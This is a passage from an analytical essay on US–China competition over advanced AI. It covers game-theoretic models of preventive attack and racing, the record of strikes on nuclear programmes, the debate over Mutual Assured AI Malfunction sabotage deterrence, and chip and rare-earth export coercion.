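| AI would cut the odds to 0.4, not 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 50% |
| AI would cut the odds to 0.6, not 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | never pays |
| War costs 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 40% |
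| War costs 0.6 instead of 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | never pays |

Powell's general condition is that fighting breaks out when the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than peace saves. In the example where the shift is certain, that amount grows by 0.5, from 0.3 to 0.8, while peace saves only the 0.2 that the two sides would spend on fighting.

For patient states that divide a stake indefinitely, the condition for war becomes Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the sudden drop in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the share of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent, a drop of more than about 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 30 per cent, the drop has to exceed 43 points, and if it destroys half, no drop is large enough. The speed of the drop matters as much as its size. When war destroys 10 per cent, a sudden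 loss of 70 points leads to war, but the same loss spread evenly over ten periods does not.

Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first brings a large advantage, because a state that holds back gives its rival the chance to strike. Suppose a state would win with probability 0.8 if it attacked but only 0.5 if its rival did, and that in a war the two sides would together suffer losses worth 0.2 of the stake. The gap of 0.3 exceeds those losses, so no division of the stake would keep both from attacking. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been so large. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders did not think the advantage was large enough to justify attacking whatever the outcome of the diplomatic dispute.

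### Attacking a rival's AI project

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. The AI research newsletter Import AI quotes their four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well preventive measures would work, what a state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last.

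After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. This reverses the usual picture, in which a trailing China attacks American data centres. The reversal makes sense if having AGI reduces the attacker's losses and makes an attack more likely to work. A state that is behind has more to fear but has to attack a stronger opponent. In the worked example, if a state's chance of winning today is 0.6 instead of 0.8, it attacks only if it thinks r is above 80 per cent.

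The example also assumes that war settles everything, whereas a strike on data centres might only delay a rival. Suppose a strike loses the attacker 0.1, including the expected retaliation, and has an even chance of preventing the shift in power without otherwise disturbing today's bargain. It is worthwhile if r is above 29 per cent, which happens to be the same threshold as for war. If the strike has only a one-in-five chance of working, r has to be above 71 per cent. If retaliation raises the loss to 0.35, the strike is never worthwhile, even with a one-in-two chance of working.

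Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the beliefs and decisions involved. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and uses ASI to mean artificial superintelligence. The argument has three premises:

- If the United States develops superintelligence alone, China will expect to lose nearly all its power, meaning that the Communist Party falls or the country is no longer a great power (70 per cent).
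- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If it does, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that attacks or the threat of them will hold the United States back. The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance that China expects ruin and acts on it, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Delaney notes that the decisions affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. Delaney's figures conflict less with Burdette and Demelash's than they seem to, because Delaney would count a cyberattack that set American AI back six months, even though it would not be a war.

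Delaney's main reason to expect an attack is a commitment problem. Once the United States had a decisive lead, nothing would force it to keep a promise to leave China's government alone. It could build its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block anyone from building a replacement without that safeguard, but Delaney thinks it might be reluctant to restrict itself that much. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments. That would remove much of the reason to attack, but only if it worked and rivals trusted it before the balance of power shifted.

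The case for attacking rests on the same assumptions as the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, a rational rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might risk a limited attack. It would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project or thought it could win the race itself. This is a sound criticism of anyone who expects superintelligence to be decisive but does not expect rivals to interfere with the race. However, Katzke and Futerman do not try to show that superintelligence would be decisive.

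Formal models don't settle that question either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated but each does better by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes the race less stable, while adding a growing risk of catastrophe from AI itself can make cooperation possible. The result therefore depends on the payoffs Root assigns, which are the very thing in dispute.

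### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent, because a state that completes one changes the balance of power quickly and for a long time. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and no rival government bombed any of their programmes before they succeeded. The clearest preventive strikes outside an existing war are Israel's on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), which covers cases up to 2000, found that governments were more likely to attack a nuclear programme, or consider it, when the two countries had already fought each other and the one seeking the bomb was highly autocratic.

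The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is the hardest case for anyone who expects power shifts to cause war. American leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, and some officers and officials wanted to attack first. But the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, so the Soviet test in August 1949 came as a surprise. The United States also had few bombs at first, while Soviet troops could have overrun Western Europe. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, judged that an atomic attack would not force Moscow to surrender and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

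The idea came up again in 1953, when Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it would "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. The government might then, he wrote, have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell sees this as a separate route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but finds it cheaper to remove the threat than to keep paying for deterrence. Eisenhower kept paying, but an AI race with no end in sight could create similar pressure.

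American officials thought less was at stake with China. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes their debate over attacking its nuclear programme. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy had his envoy, Averell Harriman, sound out Nikita Khrushchev about action against the programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack, and that China could rebuild. In September Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

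Iran was a much weaker target. By 2025 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but Israel had already damaged its air defences and badly weakened its ally Hezbollah. Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to the programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, partly over the nuclear programme. A strike that only delays a programme can lead to another strike. It can also make the target more determined to build a weapon, as the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in a 2011 study of Iraq, which set up a secret weapons programme after the raid of 1981.

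During the 2026 war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Governments evidently now regard data centres as targets, but Iran was retaliating in an existing war, not trying to stop an American AI project.

The nuclear record suggests that a government will attack a weak rival's programme when it fears the result, but that fear alone has not been enough to make it attack a great power. The number of strikes understates the effect of the threat, because some governments may have given up their programmes, or never started them, for fear of attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that large, rapid shifts in power usually result from a decision to arm, which a rival can deter by threatening war as long as it can see the arming. In their account, war comes mainly from poor information. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly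 to stop weapons programmes that had ended years earlier.

### Whether AI would shift power fast enough

An AI project is harder to judge from outside than a nuclear one, so a rival would find it difficult to choose when to attack. Delaney doubts that there is any definite point at which a project becomes intolerable. But Iraq suggests that uncertainty about a rival's program can't be relied on to prevent an attack. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues, includes opposing views on whether uncertainty or speed is more dangerous. Kreps thinks that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would invite miscalculation, and that faster, more open progress might be safer. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks that racing encourages people to cut corners, and that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed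 its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

In his chapter of the collection, Fearon doubts that AGI would shift power enough to make nuclear deterrence fail. To disarm a nuclear rival, a state would have to destroy or block nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a huge lead in wealth and conventional arms from AI could not safely invade it. If Fearon is right, a great power that falls behind in AI keeps much of its bargaining strength, and an all-out war remains about as destructive as before. Both make attacking less attractive in the worked example.

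The same holds if progress is gradual. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because otherwise other states could keep up. Jacob Stokes adds in *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers so difficult.

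Gradual progress could speed up, however, once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents arguably already show an early stage of this. Delaney expects the dangerous case to be a change over months or a few years, which would leave a rival enough time to notice and attack, but perhaps not enough to catch up. If the change took days, the rival would have no time to act, and if it took many years, the rival could probably keep up.

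Copying shortens a lead, so a government that expects to steal or reproduce its rival's models has less reason to attack. But stolen models are of limited use without the compute to run them at scale. China has less compute than the United States, so it cannot count on theft alone to catch up.

These replies make a rational preventive war much less likely than the simplest version of the argument suggests, but only if leaders believe them. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection as Fearon, points out that a government could attack because it feared its rival was about to become capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible.

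### What governments believe now

American leaders talk as though the AI race matters a great deal. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has declared that "whoever wins AI, wins". But leaders could say such things while believing only that the loser would be poorer or less influential. The argument for attack requires them to believe that the loser would soon be at the winner's mercy.

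The evidence that Chinese leaders believe this is weaker still. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The two countries' leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Neither government, therefore, probably now puts the chance of a sudden collapse of its position anywhere near 29 per cent, although outsiders can't see what leaders think in private.

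Such beliefs could change quickly, and American analysts have begun to plan for that. In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington would act against a Chinese AGI project. If China made a surprise breakthrough, he writes, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centres behind it, possibly before the system was finished. Such strikes would aim to prevent a rival's monopoly. Burdette and Demelash think an attack for that purpose is less likely than one to preserve the attacker's own monopoly.

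*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises on how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first state to develop AGI would gain an advantage called for a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants disagreed for the same reason as the two leaders in the worked example.

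Import AI points out that warning leaders how powerful AI could become may also make them more willing to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests reducing the danger, whatever leaders believe, by making American AI harder to disrupt and preparing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. In the limited-strike example, cutting the chance of success from one in two to one in five raises the level of belief needed to justify the strike from 29 to 71 per cent.

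## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

A government that fears a rival will take the lead in AI could try to prevent this without going to war, by threatening to sabotage the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that the great powers deter one another this way, and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They offer MAIM both as advice and as a forecast. In a TIME opinion piece, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that it would be rational for the United States to threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres to stop China reaching superintelligence first, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin might treat an American project the same way.

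### The threat and its trigger

MAIM applies to AI projects that could let one state dominate the others or could escape human control. The main example is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without human researchers and build ever better successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from today's use of AI to assist human researchers. They think a state that attempted a recursion would alarm even its allies, because the result might be beyond anyone's control. Data centres that only run consumer services would not be targets.

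Rivals would start by spying and covertly sabotaging training runs. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the other government a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss these steps in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also warn against hardening the sites so heavily that a rival sees it as a bid for dominance.

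Inspections would help each side tell a dangerous project from a harmless one without relying only on spies. The threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections, and checks on chip locations could later replace some of the spying. Hendrycks and Khoja see these measures as a path to an enforceable treaty, because wary rivals would not accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it.

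They think the threat is practical for now. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

### Compared with nuclear deterrence

The name is meant to echo mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. But the two differ in most of the facts a forecaster would want to know.

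| Input | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Sensors detect launches | Data centres are visible, but what the AI can do is not |
| Red line | A launch | Automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| Reliability of the response | Some weapons almost certainly survive and get through | Sabotage may fail, and projects can restart |
| Cost to the target | Destruction of the country | Delay or loss of the project, unless attacks widen |
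| Time to react | Minutes, but forces are ready | Perhaps days, perhaps years |

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, draw up a similar list and conclude that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Wildeford and Delaney judge MAIM as if it depended on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds, much as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, so the state does not need weapons that can survive a first strike.

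They are right about that, but pre-emption makes two of the other inputs matter more. A state has to judge how dangerous a project is before it attacks, without the unmistakable event that triggers retaliation, and the attack has to work because the state may not get another chance. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic. The superpowers were fairly safe from each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

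### A penalty no worse than stopping

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), all at RAND, had already questioned in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* whether the threat would deter anyone. They pointed out that a state loses its AI project whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope the project survives.

In the basic model, deterrence depends on how much a state loses if its project is sabotaged. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the state and the status quo is worth 40. If successful sabotage only returns the state to 40, trying to build superintelligence is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If a sabotaged attempt also wastes 10, the state holds back once it thinks the chance of successful sabotage is above 86 per cent. If that chance is only 50 per cent, a sabotaged attempt has to leave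 the state 60 below the status quo to deter it, as much as it hopes to gain.

There is reason to doubt that sabotage would succeed 86 per cent of the time. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last sound version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and slowed both down, but never halted either. He acknowledges that the sample is small.

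To make failure worse than stopping, a government would have to threaten things other than the AI project. That would move MAIM from deterrence by denial towards deterrence by punishment, which is usually less believable. Abecassis accepts that cautious leaders might still give up a project that was likely to fail, even if the average payoff favoured trying. But leaders who thought they were about to lose everything to a rival might be more willing than usual to gamble.

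Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money protecting its project and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it refused inspections and hardened its sites despite early sabotage, its rivals would learn what it intended. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a race, which is a weaker claim than that it would deter one. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would keep racing whatever the consequences if it faced the full response they describe, but that argument again depends largely on the more severe steps of the escalation ladder.

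### Red lines and the time to react

Abecassis thinks the biggest problem is that MAIM has no clear red line that outsiders can monitor. AI already speeds up AI research, and this effect could grow gradually until no humans are needed, so there may never be a moment that justifies an attack. A company building a better programming model will probably also build a better AI researcher. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress from a distance, when even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do and often improve a model considerably after training.

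Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. Governments can also clarify their limits through talks or, if those fail, through early acts of sabotage.

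The power-grid example supports the argument less than it seems to. Rivals may never have wanted to take down the grid, in which case there was nothing to deter. And Wildeford and Delaney argue that if vague nuclear threats do deter cyberattacks on American infrastructure, the same threats could also deter China from sabotaging American data centres. They cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack.

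Abecassis also thinks that a recursion, in which AI automates AI research, could move too fast for a rival to notice and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. Abecassis notes that even if they are right, a rival that waits for automated research to begin would be acting about as late as it possibly could.

Inspections would give earlier warning, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular. A government needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, but it can't obtain them without a believable threat of sabotage. It could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centres or non-AI assets, but the other side would have every reason to resist such blackmail.

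Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. Outsiders can see both more easily, though such a limit would also delay harmless uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM could move to earlier lines once inspections exist, but how to get those inspections remains in dispute.

### Whether a rival would attack

Rehman and colleagues doubt that either country could carry out the upper steps of the escalation ladder. As Mazarr restates their argument, only nuclear weapons would let one side hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. Their objection is much weaker against the lower steps. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence services already routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. That makes sabotage more likely, but it doesn't mean leaders would approve an attack that could start a war.

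Wildeford and Delaney add that a victim might not know who had attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. That is true if the aim is only to break the project. But their escalation ladder is also a way of communicating with the rival. An anonymous attack lowers the risk of retaliation but communicates very little, because a company whose training run fails may blame a software bug or suspect the wrong country.

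Rehman and colleagues worry most about miscalculation. Because nobody could tell when a rival's project had become critical, each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", which might create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that talks and inspections would reduce the danger.

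MAIM's proponents are right that the fear would exist anyway, but publicly adopting the policy could make it worse. A government that announces it will strike first gives its rival a reason to expect an attack and prepare its own. No two great powers have tried an arrangement like this, so whether the announcement or the inspections would have the larger effect is a matter of judgement.

### How the formal models reach opposite answers

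Game theorists have modelled the race with rational players and reached very different conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states competing to deploy AGI first, and in its model no catastrophe is bad enough to stop them. Deploying costs I and is safe with probability π, in which case the winner takes a prize V. Otherwise both states suffer ruin, D. Going first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting is worth −(1 − π)D, because the rival deploys instead and may ruin both. The ruin term appears in both expressions and cancels out, so a state goes first whenever V exceeds I/π.

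Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation. A state that does not strike stays safe, so striking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I at 1 and π at 0.1, raising D from 100 to 1,000 raises this threshold from 910 to 9,010, but the threshold for racing to AGI stays at 10. When the damage from ruin is 100 and the prize is worth between 10 and 910, both states race even though each expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

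The result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the first state waits. If the rival instead deploys with probability k, and a state loses nothing when neither deploys, the threshold becomes (I + (1 − k)(1 − π)D)/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed if ruin costs 100 | Prize needed if ruin costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (Tan's AGI race) | 10 | 10 |
| 99 per cent | 19 | 100 |
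| 90 per cent | 100 | 910 |
| 50 per cent | 460 | 4,510 |
| 0 per cent (the nuclear formula) | 910 | 9,010 |

Even a 1 per cent chance that the rival will hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. Tan's players have no way to stop each other, but if a state could sabotage its rival or verify a pause, it would be less than certain that the rival would go ahead. Tan says the model fits how the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 as experts warned of disaster. But they would also have sped up if their leaders thought disaster unlikely.

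Tan's race can get worse if a state trusts its own AGI even slightly more than its rival's. If ruin means a loss of 100, and a state thinks its own AGI has an 11 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance, it will go first even if the prize is worth nothing. Tan also warns that inspections could backfire near the end, because a trailing state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan proposes combining inspections with a promise to share the prize. In the example, the loser would have to receive nearly half the prize before the states would wait as long as a single decision-maker acting for both would want.

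*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that each choose a baseline or accelerated pace before the race starts. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c. When (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country will accelerate whatever the other does.

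If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. When c is 10, two cautious countries get 60 each, but either could get 66 by accelerating alone, so both accelerate and end up with 50, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, accelerating alone brings only 56, so mutual caution is stable. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate should still accelerate, because it would get 40 instead of 24. The shared cost doesn't affect that choice, since both countries bear it either way, just as in Tan's model. The studies differ mainly in whether the countries can still avoid a race.

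Abraham and colleagues also study a version in which the countries choose a fixed pace and AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose c is 10 and, until AGI arrives, each country gains 1 more per round from mutual caution than it would from accelerating alone. Mutual caution is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below about 14 per cent. This assumes that caution is more beneficial before AGI arrives, which may not be true for companies that earn money from each new model.

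In the single-round version of Root's model, also from RAND, both sides sabotage each other in equilibrium. MAIM instead predicts that the threat of sabotage will keep them from racing. Root finds that repeating the game makes the competition worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support restraint if the countries value future gains enough. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that repeated interaction will calm the rivalry.

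Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest would lead states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to put safety first and avoids that risk. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to. The researchers set the value of a safe win at 1 and calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better choice. Their formulas give these thresholds for two evenly matched states.

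| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, capability largely decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, chance plays a larger part | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, capability largely decides | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each should do whatever it expects the other to do. Someone always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, so giving chance a larger role only makes speed less decisive. It does not represent doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, although they describe it that way.

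A clear lead changes each state's best choice. If one state would win 95 per cent of the time when both made the same choice, it should pause whether its rival races or pauses. The trailing state should race unless the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 3.9, because cutting corners gives it its only real chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments may be closer to accepting a moratorium than people assume, because concern about AI is rising. They cite open letters, polls and the safety institutes that several governments have set up. Most of this evidence comes from Western experts and the public, so it is a weak guide to how Chinese or American leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing the race. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The thresholds are still useful because they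 show how strongly leaders would have to fear a loss of control before stopping served their interests.

### Riding out a rival's progress

Frelinger and Mueller prefer deterrence by denial, which would make sabotage unrewarding, to threatening sabotage themselves. Their AGI Rideout strategy, inspired by the changes that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, would harden American AI and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces. It aims to avoid disaster and keep as many options open as possible whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

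Mazarr's similar proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, adds reassurance by having the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also watch each other closely and invest enough to keep pace. To survive an attack, they could hide, disperse and duplicate their AI facilities. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to do this even if no attack ever comes: countries that handle accidents and misuse well may gain more from AI in the long run.

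Much of what Rideout calls for is the reverse of what MAIM requires. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should oppose the highest level of security at AI companies, so that rivals can see inside projects and disable them with cyberattacks instead of missiles. Supporters of Rideout want those projects to survive. A rival might then conclude that it was about to lose its last chance to stop an American breakthrough, and attack before the work was finished. Resilience also doesn't stop a reckless project from losing control of its own AI.

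Mazarr thinks progress will be gradual and uneven enough that no single breakthrough gives one side absolute dominance. If that is right, states have time to build resilience, and their rivals have little reason to attack while they do. Mazarr accepts that a sudden threshold could change this. The choice between MAIM and Rideout therefore depends largely on how quickly an AI lead could become decisive, and on whether hardening would reassure a rival or alarm it.

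### When leaders misjudge how close a rival is

US officials have already misjudged China's progress in AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was much cheaper to develop than leading American models. R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations, according to Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which US officials see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and think China is close to superintelligence.

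Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is about to start an intelligence recursion that would shift the balance of power. A government's intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where this was true and 10 per cent of cases where it was false. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is about 30 per cent. In the earlier example of a limited strike with an even chance of working, attacking was the better choice if the chance of real danger was above 29 per cent. A rational government would therefore attack, even though seven in ten such alarms are false. A leader who mistook the service's 80 per cent detection rate for the chance that the alarm was right would attack even if the strike had only a one-in-five chance of working.

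Deterrence logic is most reliable in predicting that rivals will spy on each other's AI projects and sometimes sabotage them covertly. Both are fairly cheap, can start early and don't require a government to know exactly how far along its rival is. The prediction that red lines will keep a stable peace is much less reliable, because it depends on that knowledge. A government that underestimates its rival will make its threat too late. One that overestimates its rival may attack a state that has crossed no line, and if states expect to be attacked whatever they do, they have no reason to hold back.

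The models' predictions of restraint can also fail when leaders make such mistakes. In the example from Abraham and colleagues, caution is stable if both countries put the chance of AGI arriving in the next round at 10 per cent, but not if they put it at 20. Leaders who wrongly believe that a rival will deploy regardless of what they do will behave as Tan predicts, even though the prediction's assumption is false. In the moratorium model, if the loss from catastrophe is set at 2, a state with a large lead should pause, but it will race if it mistakenly believes it is far behind. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause easier to sustain. That may be true when leaders know they are uncertain, but not when they are confident and wrong about who is ahead.

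Rideout depends less on accurate estimates, because a well-protected project is a poor target whether or not the rival's fears are justified. But the protection takes time to build, and a rival that overestimates the project may act before it is finished. A forecaster should therefore put a much higher probability on covert disruption than on open strikes. The estimate for open strikes should rise if a government believes both that its rival is close and that it will soon lose its chance to interfere.

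## Coercion with chip exports and rare earths

MAIM has no track record, but the United States and China have restricted each other's supplies of chips and minerals several times since 2022, mostly in public. Outsiders can see what each government threatened, how the other replied and sometimes what each had expected. A round can end with one side ignoring a threat that the other never carries out, with both sides withdrawing measures, or with damage that neither wanted.

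### What each side can withhold

The United States can withhold from China the best AI chips, the software for designing chips and, with Dutch and Japanese help, the machines for making them. China's main leverage is its supply of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets for motors and missiles. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also dominates the production of gallium, which chipmakers need.

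| What a government withholds | How soon it hurts | How soon the target can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI chips | Slowly, since installed chips keep working | Partly at once, with rented, smuggled or weaker chips; probably years for the best |
| Chinese rare earths | About two months in 2025 | Years |
| Ordinary car chips packaged in China | Weeks | Months, or longer if carmakers must approve new parts |

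Suppose a Chinese AI company would have doubled its compute every year, but export controls stop it from buying any more chips. After one month it has 94 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, and after a year it has half. A car factory that runs out of rare-earth magnets stops production. China's rare-earth controls are therefore better for forcing a quick concession, while American chip controls are better for slowing a rival down.

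### From chip controls to a tariff war

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said three weeks earlier that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. Washington was not asking China to change any policy, so Beijing could not end the controls by making concessions. A forecaster weighing China's gains and losses would have expected it to invest in its own chips and retaliate only where doing so would do it little harm.

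China's mineral controls roughly followed this pattern until 2025. ICAS (2025), a paper from a Washington think tank set up with Chinese funding, matches the controls to the American moves that preceded them. In April 2023 China proposed restricting exports of technology for making rare-earth magnets, and that August it began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. That one-day gap is much better evidence of motive than a gap of six months, which is weak evidence.

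These measures did not deter further American controls, if that was Beijing's aim. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear trend of expanding controls since 2022, despite some reversals. Washington seems to have expected that it could tolerate China's retaliation, and for more than two years it could.

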